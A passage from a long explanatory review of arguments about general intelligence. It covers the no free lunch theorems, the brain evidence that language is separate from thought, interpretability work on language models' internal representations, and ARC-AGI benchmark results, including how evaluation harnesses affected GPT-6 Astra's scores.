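|---|---|---|---|
| Both open | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Open, closed | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Closed, open | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both closed | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The remaining guess, closed then open, also averages one. If all four combinations are equally likely, no rule for guessing beats any other, because you can't infer anything about the other two shops from the first. Checking more shops doesn't help either. If you have checked 999 of 1,000 shops, the last one is open in one of the two remaining combinations and closed in the other.

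*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proves the general version by the same kind of counting. With n items, k possible labels and m labels already known, there are k^(n−m) ways to label all the items that fit the known labels. In the example that is 2^(3−1) = 4. For any unseen item, each label is correct in the same number of these labellings, so every method is right one time in k on average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) applies the result to scientists. If two scientists choose from the same set of learning algorithms in different ways, the theorem implies that there is no prior reason to prefer one scientist's hypothesis to the other's.

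LeCun takes the theorem to mean that any learning system can learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, so no intelligence can be completely general. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) similarly argues that a method that does better than chance on some problems must do worse on others, so "general learning" means nothing until someone specifies which problems are likely to come up.

### What the theorem leaves open

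The average in the table treats every combination as equally likely, but in the real world some are more likely than others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that, under this assumption, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

Shops on the same street often follow the same custom. Suppose all three are open a quarter of the time, all three are closed a quarter of the time, and the other six combinations share the remaining half equally. Once you know that the first shop is open, there is a one in two chance that the other two are also open, and a one in six chance of each other combination. Guessing "both open" now gets 2 × ½ + 1 × ⅙ + 1 × ⅙ = 1.33 right on average, while guessing "both closed" gets only 0.67. But guessing "both open" still gets none right when the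 other two shops are closed. This is a small instance of Tooby's law, because a rule that helps you on most streets misleads you on that one. How much this matters depends on how often you come across such a street.

A learner that works in many fields needs an assumption that holds in many fields. Lattimore and Hutter propose simplicity, measured by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A short program can print a million ones, but a program that prints the results of a million coin tosses would almost certainly have to contain the whole list. Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses, and at most about one string in half a million can be shortened by 20 or more binary digits. The theorem therefore averages over problems that are almost all noise, and a learner loses little by being unable to predict noise.

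In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues tested whether data from unrelated fields share this kind of simplicity. They took tables of data on subjects such as clicks on adverts and airline delays, arranged the numbers like the pixels of a picture, and gave them to neural networks designed to recognise images. The networks learned the data even though the tables had no spatial structure for them to use. A mathematical guarantee based on how far the trained networks could be compressed accounted for most of their success. They also found that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complicated ones, as did similar networks before any training.

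This is good evidence that one kind of learner can cope with many kinds of problem. It can't show that the learner would cope with problems nobody has thought of, because people collected all the data for their own purposes. LeCun has a related worry that any measure of complexity counts only a tiny number of things as simple, and that the choice of measure determines which ones. Lattimore and Hutter partly answer this. Changing the programming language changes a Kolmogorov complexity by at most a fixed amount, which stops mattering when there are enough data, so simplicity in this sense isn't just a matter of human taste.

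A preference for simple rules can also mislead. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of labelling each four-digit binary number from 0000 to 1111 with its first digit. A learner that sees only the first eight numbers sees only the label zero, so the simplest rule is "always zero", which is wrong for the other eight. If it had seen a random selection, it would probably have found the right rule. A species that has encountered only one part of the world could make the same mistake, and this seems to be the best way to understand the blind spots LeCun describes.

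People can also get their assumptions from teachers and books. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that receives only data. Many standard algorithms also need a model, a set of assumptions that the user chooses for each application. The paper concludes that no learner can work everywhere from data alone, but that this doesn't make all learners equally good. Similarly, a medical student looking at X-rays has already learned anatomy from someone else. Much of the human brain's apparent generality may come from this ability to adopt assumptions from others.

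The theorem shows that every learner is specialised to some extent, which Hassabis had already conceded. He and LeCun disagree about how specialised people are, and the theorem gives no way to measure that.

### What people can do and what they can learn

Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether a system must be able to do tasks straight away or only be able to learn them. The difference is large in people. Hardly anyone can fly a helicopter, read Hungarian and repair a violin, but a healthy young adult could probably learn any of these in a few years.

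*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025) defines AGI by present skill, using the breadth and depth of human abilities as the standard because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. It tests AI systems on a list of abilities that psychologists have identified in people. When it was published, AI systems could solve roughly half of the tests, many of which were easy for people. Goldfeder and colleagues object that a definition tied to human beings isn't general. That is a fair criticism of the name, but it is still useful to test whether a machine has the breadth of a person.

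Hassabis is describing what a brain could learn with unlimited time, memory and data, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can learn, and how well, with the time and memory it has. Both statements can be true. For example, a person could in principle work through every line of a chess game on paper, but would die long before finishing. The practical question is what share of the world's useful tasks a person can learn within a working life. Nobody has measured this, and doing so would probably need a list of useful tasks that wasn't drawn up by people.

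*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) starts from the same premise as LeCun but keeps the word "general". If human intelligence consists mostly of brittle expertise in separate domains, it argues, then a collection of millions of specialised programs for tasks such as diagnosing retinal diseases, managing supply chains and reading legal documents would also count as general intelligence. However many skills such a collection had, somebody would have to build another program when a new disease appeared that none of the existing ones covered, so the ability to learn would belong to the builder rather than the collection.

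### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks outside the human domain. They measure it by how fast the system acquires new skills. They acknowledge that this is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, but they reject both the word "general" and the use of human performance as the benchmark.

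Their definition has some of the faults they find in others. They say that a good definition must lead to a clear measure of progress, and they criticise definitions that require an ever-growing list of tests. But a system that learns languages quickly and crafts slowly has no single speed of learning, which is the same objection that Chilson and Schwitzgebel made to a single scale of intelligence. They also count tasks outside the human domain only if those tasks have "utility", a term they don't define. The restriction is sensible, because without it the system would have to learn all the patternless rules too. But if they can leave out useless tasks, so can Hassabis when he calls the brain general.

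They also predict that specialised systems will outperform general ones, and argue that the AI that predicts the shapes of proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein shapes because its designers built and trained it for that task, and training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at each. They add that if a system divides finite energy among infinitely many tasks, each task's share approaches zero.

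This assumes that effort spent on one task does nothing for the others. When tasks share structure, as Goldblum and colleagues found in data from different fields, some of the effort spent on one also helps with others. Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a single system might match the specialists if it became specialised internally, for example by sending different questions to different parts of the network, as some large models already do. With that allowance the prediction is hard to refute, because any successful all-purpose system could turn out to contain specialists. The prediction also loses most of its importance for users, who would still have one machine that could both work on proteins and do laundry.

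### Room above and beside the human level

Kelly argued against superhuman AI on the grounds that human intelligence is specialised, and Chollet used the same premise in a 2017 essay to argue against the intelligence explosion. LeCun and his co-authors also hold that human intelligence is specialised, but they expect machines to surpass people. LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and he prefers the term "artificial super intelligence" because it does not depend on any assumption about human intelligence.

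If human intelligence is specialised, copying the human mind and running it faster is a less promising route to superintelligence. Engineers could expect a faster copy of a universal problem-solving faculty to succeed at everything. But if the mind is a collection of adaptations to one way of life, a faithful copy would have the same gaps at any speed.

Specialisation in human intelligence would mostly support the assumption that machines can exceed the human level. If natural selection fitted people to a few kinds of problem and they handle the rest with abilities that evolved for other purposes, there is no reason to expect their performance on the rest to be near the best possible. Chess bears this out, since engines now beat the best human players. The room for improvement varies by task, however. A child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and no superintelligence could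 do better. The success of chess engines doesn't show how much room there is in tasks such as persuading a voter or running a laboratory.

Tooby's unexplored programs suggest that machines could also have kinds of thinking that people don't have at all. He calls the number of possible programs limitless, but it doesn't follow that any one machine could hold them all, or that its skill at a given task could increase for ever. The argument that human intelligence is narrow also implies that a superhuman machine would have blind spots.

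We also can't learn much from the quarrel over the word about when such machines will arrive. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January 2026 both men said large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence, and that Hassabis called current systems "nowhere near" it. Later in the year he still thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder.

Designing AI systems is a task that humans can do, so under the definition that Goldfeder and colleagues chose, a machine with superhuman adaptable intelligence could learn to do it better than people. That is the only ability Good's argument requires, whether or not anybody calls the machine general. Goldfeder and colleagues don't discuss this consequence.

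## Whether language is the same thing as thought

At Davos, LeCun and Hassabis at least agreed that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence. A common argument for that view is that language and thought are separate abilities in the human brain, and language only expresses thoughts that come from elsewhere. A language model learns from language, so it may have copied the expression of intelligence without the intelligence. If so, its fluent writing is no sign that a machine can reproduce human intelligence. There is good evidence that language and thought are separate in people, but the support for the conclusion about language models is much weaker.

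### How neuroscientists find the language network

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews two decades of research on whether people think in language. Much of that research depends on locating the brain areas that process language in each volunteer. The volunteer reads ordinary sentences and then strings of made-up words, such as "u blunker o stowlaf", in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood supply. Both tasks involve recognising letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The areas that respond more strongly to the sentences are that person's language network, which lies in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas respond when people produce or understand sentences, whether in speech, writing or sign language, so they seem to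 store knowledge of the language itself rather than of its sounds or letters.

The researchers then measure the same areas while the volunteer does other tasks in the scanner. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these areas show little activity during arithmetic, formal logic, demanding memory tasks and reasoning about what other people believe. The areas also show little activity when programmers read computer code, although code looks like writing. Arithmetic and code instead activate the multiple demand network, which responds to difficult tasks of many kinds.

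In *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning*, Kean, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) applied the method to induction (working out a rule from examples) and deduction (checking whether a conclusion follows from its premises). They scanned 29 healthy adults, according to PsyPost's *Neuroscientists reveal that logical reasoning does not require language*. Neither kind of reasoning used the language network. Induction activated the multiple demand network, but deduction did not, which MIT's McGovern Institute called surprising. Deduction instead drew on regions outside both networks.

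Pictures of events also activate the language network, though less than sentences about the same events do. Some neuroscientists have objected that language is widely distributed throughout the brain, and Fedorenko and colleagues have published a reply. Scans can show that an area is active during a task, but to find out whether the task needs that area, researchers have to study people who have lost it.

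### Patients who calculate without grammar

In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Varley, Klessinger and colleagues tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage. They chose language and arithmetic tasks that need the same kind of structure. Swapping the nouns in "the man killed the lion" changes the meaning, just as swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer. The language test had 100 sentences, and guessing would get about 50 of them right.

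| Test | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming pictures aloud (of 60) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (of 100) | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Subtraction in either order (of 40) | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division in either order (of 40) | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets (of 64) | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The bracket sums included 36 ÷ (3 × 2), which equals 6 but comes to 24 if you ignore the brackets and work from left to right. The three men made that kind of mistake only seven times between them. All the questions were in digits, and the men could use pencil and paper. They were not silently calculating in number words. S.O., a former university professor, could write the correct word for only 14 per cent of quantities up to twenty, but he got every one right in digits.

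Other patients with severe aphasia can still reason about causes, find their way around and work out what someone else believes, as Fedorenko and colleagues report. Deccan Herald's *Do we need language to think?* adds that people with aphasia can play chess and see that if 123 becomes 321, then 456 should become 654.

These patients are not typical. *Lesion-symptom mapping* (2025) reports that roughly 30 per cent of stroke survivors have trouble with numbers, and that the worst problems consistently occur with global aphasia, in which patients lose most of their language. Fedorenko and colleagues plausibly suggest that one injury often damages both networks because they lie close together. A few clear cases are enough to show that an adult can calculate without grammar, however many other patients lose both abilities. They don't show that healthy people never use language to help them calculate.

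Language can also survive when thought is impaired. People with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have varying degrees of intellectual disability, but their command of grammar and word meaning is close to typical. Some people with brain damage speak normally but have difficulty solving problems. Researchers tested both abilities in these cases.

All this evidence comes from brains that have finished learning. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that two abilities can rely on different mechanisms in an adult even if they developed together. Varley and colleagues raise the same caveat about their own patients, who learned arithmetic before they lost their grammar. The best evidence on this point comes from deaf children whose parents can't sign and who therefore spend years with little or no language. Fedorenko and colleagues say that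 this deprivation harms the children's thinking in many ways and delays some kinds of reasoning, but that the children can still learn mathematics and reason about causes. So language seems to help thinking a great deal, but not to be necessary for it.

### Chomsky's view that language is for thinking

The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that language is mainly an instrument of thought. On his account, the mind has a system for combining concepts into structures of unlimited length, and speech is a secondary use of it. One of his arguments is that language is badly designed for communication, since many sentences are ambiguous. A listener who hears "I saw the man with the telescope" can't tell who had the telescope.

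Fedorenko and colleagues use ambiguity to argue the opposite. Thoughts don't seem ambiguous to the person having them, so a language that had developed for thinking should not be ambiguous either. Ambiguity is useful for communication because it lets speakers reuse short words and leave out what the listener already knows. But this reply doesn't fully answer Chomsky. He would say that the telescope sentence corresponds to two different structures in the mind, each of them clear, which happen to sound alike when spoken.

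Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, a reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Inner speech makes this view attractive, but the patients in Sheffield are a problem for it because they could still work out nested brackets even though their language was severely impaired.

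Varley and colleagues describe the one good reply open to a defender of Chomsky, which is that a single mechanism may handle structure in both sentences and calculations, and the brain damage may only have cut it off from words. But they also cite children who have trouble with language but not mathematics, or the reverse, which suggests two mechanisms. Fedorenko and colleagues also argue that the language network is abstract enough to be the core faculty that Chomsky and his co-authors described in 2002. If the system that builds structure is somewhere else and needs no words, the disagreement is largely about whether to call it language.

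If Chomsky were right, language would be more than the expression of thought, and the argument against language models would fail at its first step. He doesn't draw that conclusion. In a 2023 newspaper essay with Watumull and Ian Roberts, he argued that the models differ profoundly from people in how they reason and use language.

### Formal and functional competence

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald and colleagues (2023) use the brain evidence to separate two skills that people usually show together. Formal linguistic competence is getting the form of language right, including its sounds, word endings, grammar and word meanings. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also draws on reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. For example, "She poured the coffee into a cup with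 no bottom so that she could drink it later" is grammatical, but it makes no sense because a cup with no bottom can't hold coffee.

They argued that training on word prediction had already given language models impressive formal competence, but that functional competence was harder to achieve consistently and often required more than next-word prediction. They also suggested that models might reason better if the two skills were as separate in them as in the brain. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes that if today's models lack that separation, developers may need new designs or training methods that encourage it.

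The reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 have weakened part of this view. Developers make them by training a language model further on problems with checkable answers and rewarding the written chains of steps that lead to correct ones. GPT-6 Astra's record in mathematics and the research that AI systems now do at Anthropic both require more than good grammar. As far as outsiders know, developers achieved these results without deliberately separating language from reasoning inside the models.

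Mahowald and colleagues' prediction about how it would happen has done better. They expected developers to go beyond predicting text, and developers have, by adding rewards for correct answers and tools that run code. It is less clear that developers had to. The extra training might create the ability to reason, or it might mostly make an existing ability reliable, and benchmark scores for the finished models can't distinguish these possibilities.

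### Bender's octopus

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist, made a more radical objection in 2020. They distinguished the form of language from its meaning, which they defined as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it. Text contains only form, and they argued that a system trained on nothing else cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. Their distinction differs from that of Mahowald and colleagues, though *Large Language Models* (2023) notes a similarity between the two.

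They illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. It handles small talk well, but then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't invent anything useful.

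A current chatbot would give that islander sensible advice. Bender could reply that the chatbot has had far more text than the octopus, including plenty about bears, and that good advice doesn't show that it knows what the words refer to. Many models also take in images, and reasoning models learn from whether their answers were correct, so they no longer fit her description of a system trained on form alone. This makes her argument less applicable to today's systems but does less to weaken the argument itself. For text alone, the best reply comes from studying what happens inside the models.

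### What Gurnee and colleagues measured

In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of what language models represent as they compute an answer. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called its activation, which each layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for each token it could produce next. The team wanted to interpret the activations in the middle layers.

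For each layer they measured how a small change in the activation changes the final layer's numbers, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the result over a thousand prompts. The average is a grid of numbers, J. If h is an activation and W is the model's own table for converting final-layer numbers into token scores, then

readout = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The tokens at the top of the readout are the words that the activation tends to make the model say at some point, on average over many contexts, whether or not it is about to say them. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens.

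When researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers then swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation and left everything else unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of spider and none of ant would now have 5 of ant and none of spider. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

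Across 50 two-step questions like this, the swap produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in a smaller model. Swapping the intermediate word took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate word to work out the answer, rather than "ant" just carrying a trace of "6". When another Claude model was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared in its layers in that order.

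Two further results bear on Bender's argument. When researchers replaced a model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China", the model could answer different questions with China's capital, language and continent, so it used the same representation for several tasks. The swap was less reliable over a wider set of questions, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. When they asked a model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", they found the English word "big" in its middle layers, and replacing that with "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". A representation that works across tasks and languages is hard to describe as a memory of which words follow which.

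The team also suppressed the ten strongest of these word-like components at each token. The model still judged grammar and answered factual multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it did much worse at two-step reasoning. This seems to match the split between formal and functional competence only partly, because translation and sonnet-writing also got worse, while recognising facts, a functional skill, was largely unaffected. Gurnee and colleagues instead describe the division as between automatic and flexible processing, which fits their results better.

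The suppression hurt the model's performance on school arithmetic problems much less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. The written words partly substituted for the internal representations. Varley's patients also had pencil and paper, but they wrote digits because they had lost the words. In this respect, a language model relies on language for thinking more than those patients did.

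### What the internal evidence leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues built their method to find things a model could output in words, so it can't show that models think only in words. It covers only concepts with single-token names, and lists them without showing how they relate. If the readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", a reader can't tell from it whose legs they are. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and attempts to swap small numbers often failed.

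The study doesn't show that the models are conscious either. It borrows from global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences. Anthropic invited outside comments, including *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* by Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the theory's developers. They exchanged questions with the team during the work, and the report changed partly in response, so their commentary is useful but not a fully independent check. The team released its code, so other researchers can try the method.

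The experiments also do not connect the word "spider" to actual spiders. Bender could accept the results and say that the model has learned an elaborate set of relations among "spider", "web" and "8", all of which are still forms, and the swaps would not refute her. But her octopus was supposed to fail at new problems because it lacked meaning, and representations that a model can reuse in new questions are the sort of thing it would need to solve them. Her objection still applies to whether a machine has intelligence in the way people do, but it has much less force against the claim that a machine could match human results.

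### From the brain to the text

Even if language and thought are completely separate in the brain, and the language network only puts thoughts into words, the words can still carry enough information for a machine to learn how the thoughts led to one another. Similarly, the brain areas that control a chess player's hand don't choose the moves, but a written record of the game still contains a great deal about how to play chess.

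Training also doesn't confine a model to the job that the language network does in people. It rewards the model for predicting the next token, and a model can predict "8" at the end of the sentence about webs more easily if it has identified "spider". The training text also includes much that people process largely with other brain areas, such as code and arithmetic.

Gurnee and colleagues found that a model trained only to predict text already had the word-like representations and used them. This is better evidence that text prediction can produce some machinery for reasoning in steps than the success of reasoning models, whose extra training makes it hard to tell how much of their ability comes from predicting text. It doesn't show that text prediction can produce all the reasoning people do.

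According to MIT's *Separating logic and language*, Kean thinks that exploring the differences between the models and the brain might help people design future models. She doesn't draw the sceptical conclusion from her results. Using them to guide design is reasonable, since the brain's way of organising thought may have advantages even if it isn't the only way.

The sceptic's best remaining argument comes from the theory that language is for communication. If speakers leave out what listeners already know, then text will contain the least about what people most widely know. The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a related point about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't put into words. How much is missing from text probably varies a lot by subject. Few people could learn to ride a bicycle from a description, for example. The evidence that the brain separates language from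 thought is strongest for arithmetic and logic. These are also among the subjects where text is least likely to leave things out, because people write out the steps so that others can check them.

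## What abstraction is and how far machines have it

A model trained on millions of worked sums may do arithmetic well but still be unable to find a rule that nobody has written down. Finding such a rule takes abstraction, which is picking out the structure that different cases share and applying it to a new case. Someone who has seen traffic back up behind a closed lane and bathwater drain slowly through a narrow pipe may notice that in both cases one narrow point limits how fast everything behind it can move. She uses abstraction when she applies this to work out why patients wait so long in a hospital with a single X-ray machine.

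Memorising is different, because someone who has memorised the answers to past exam questions can answer only those questions. Interpolation means estimating a value that lies between known ones. If flats of 60 and 80 square metres rent for 900 and 1,100 euros, one of 70 probably costs about 1,000. This works for new cases only when they closely resemble the old ones. People can also use abstract words without being able to abstract, for example by reciting the definition of symmetry but failing to see that a pattern is symmetrical. Large language models clearly have the words. Their training text is also so large that it may include a question that is new to the person asking it, so ordinary questions are a poor test of whether a model has anything more.

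### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argued that AI researchers were wrong to measure intelligence by comparing the skill of people and machines at particular tasks. Designers can give a machine as much skill at a task as they like by building in knowledge of it or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used a general ability to learn it. A chess program's strength is not evidence of such an ability, because its programmers may have supplied the intelligence.

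He therefore defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency. Leaving out some weights, the measure for a task that a system has learned to a given standard is

difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience),

averaged over all the tasks under consideration. The difficulty of generalising is greater the less the test resembles the training. Suppose two people reach the same level of Hungarian, one after 200 hours of lessons and the other after 2,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent by this measure. If she already spoke Finnish, a related language, some of her advantage came from prior knowledge and doesn't count.

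Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of computer programs, which nobody can calculate in general, so he needed a practical test. It had to give every solver the same small amount of experience and assume very little knowledge. He based that knowledge on a theory in developmental psychology that people are born expecting the world to contain lasting objects and agents with goals, and expecting things to have number and position. The test excludes language and anything learned at school, leaving the solver to find a new rule in a few examples, which is abstraction.

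Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. He doesn't claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence, and *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply, questions whether everything we intuitively mean by the word reduces to efficiency. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more serious problem, that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

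### One puzzle with two rules

In this puzzle of the same kind, each grid is a single row of squares and the answer is one square. Researchers usually give language models the grids as digits. Here 1 is blue, 2 is red, 3 is green, 4 is yellow and 5 is grey.

| Row | As digits | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, red, green | 1 2 3 | Red |
| Yellow, green, blue | 4 3 1 | Green |
| Grey, yellow, green, red, blue | 5 4 3 2 1 | Green |
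| Red, blue, yellow, green, grey | 2 1 4 3 5 | ? |

The hidden rule is to take the colour in the middle, so the answer is yellow. Memorising the examples doesn't help, because the new row isn't among them and yellow isn't the answer to any of them. "Take the second square" fits the first two examples but not the third.

A solver that reads digits could use another rule, because the answer in all three examples is also the middle number by size, such as 3 out of 1, 3 and 4. On the new row this rule gives 3, or green, which is wrong. But if the new row had been blue, green, yellow, both rules would have given green, and a tester who checked only the answer couldn't have told which one the solver used. The number rule is a shortcut that fits the examples but relies on digits the testers chose arbitrarily, and it would fail if they chose different ones.

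### The scores from 2019 to 2026

The first version of ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, went unsolved for about five years. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 competition that offered $600,000 for a score above 85 per cent, in which the best program reached about 54. Soon afterwards, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 per cent, or 88 with more computing. People averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier set.

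In May 2025, *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues) introduced harder puzzles, on which the best models scored about 3 per cent. The winner of that year's competition reached 24 per cent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. However, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar scores could differ more than a thousandfold in cost efficiency.

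ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small games that come without instructions. The player has to find out by acting what the controls do and what counts as winning. As The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports, people solved all 135 games, while the best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37 per cent. The score for each level is

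(human's actions ÷ AI's actions)²,

with a maximum of 100 per cent. An AI that solves a level with twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent, and one that needs five times as many gets 4. So a very low score doesn't mean that a model solved nothing.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on the same day, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, and EconoTimes (2026) still reported both on 28 October.

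### Why Astra has two scores

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, a program that shows it the state of the game, passes on its moves and controls how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reports results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the older parts of a long session.

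| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The run that scored 99.9 per cent cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the one that scored 62.7.

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent instead of 7.8 when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Chollet replied that settings open to every customer are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of it are not. The spring results show why he makes this distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which people had built a harness by hand, mostly from their own understanding, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

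TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that people were comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The objection is good, but the headline overstates it. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games and only lets the model keep what it has already worked out, as human players do. The higher score therefore seems the better measure of what Astra can do, and the lower one is better for comparing it with other companies' models.

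With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. (In March, The Decoder had described the human standard as the second-best of ten first-time players, which is harder to beat than the median.) Astra also invented a compact notation to note where the controls were and the order in which to use them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but is "not claiming that it is AGI". The test's games are small, with fixed rules and definite goals, so they leave out much of the real world's complexity. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement.

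### Right answers from unintended rules

A group led by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has studied how models reach their answers. For *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell wrote 480 puzzles meant to be easy for people. The puzzles are variations on 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different", so a solver who has a concept should manage all its variations. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports early scores of 91 per cent for people, 52 per cent for the winner of an earlier ARC contest and 25 per cent for GPT-4.

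Two years later, Beger and colleagues asked three reasoning models to state their rule in words along with each answer. They sorted the rules into those the puzzle's designers intended, those that fit the examples in some unintended way, and those that were wrong. They compared the models' rules with those that people had written down in the 2023 study.

| Solver | Correct answers | Share of these with an unintended or wrong rule |
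|---|---|---|
| People (first attempt) | 73% | about 7% |
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |

The models in this table received the grids as digits and could run computer code. One puzzle asked for the middle colour in a row. Claude got the right answer with a rule that found the least common values, sorted them, and returned the second smallest if there were several.

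The gap between people and models is less certain than the table suggests. Beger and colleagues couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules that went with people's correct answers. If those rules were like the rest, people used an unintended or wrong rule about 9 per cent of the time, still far less often than o3. If they were all unintended or wrong, the figure would be 26 per cent, about the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't take shortcuts based on numbers. Nobody has tested whether people given digits would use the same shortcuts.

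A separate experiment by Beger and colleagues did not require judging anyone's rules. It replaced the ten digits in the ARC puzzles with symbols such as "&" and "#", without changing the puzzles themselves. GPT-5.2's average score fell from 79 to 65 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and from 23 to 15 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Part of its success evidently depended on the familiar digits, but it kept more than four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score without them.

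When the puzzles were shown as pictures instead of digits, the scores understated how well o3 grasped the rules. It stated the intended rule for 40 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29 per cent, because it often understood a puzzle and then failed to draw the answer. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2026) similarly attributes about 80 per cent of the failures of vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, to errors of perception.

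### Using the same rule again

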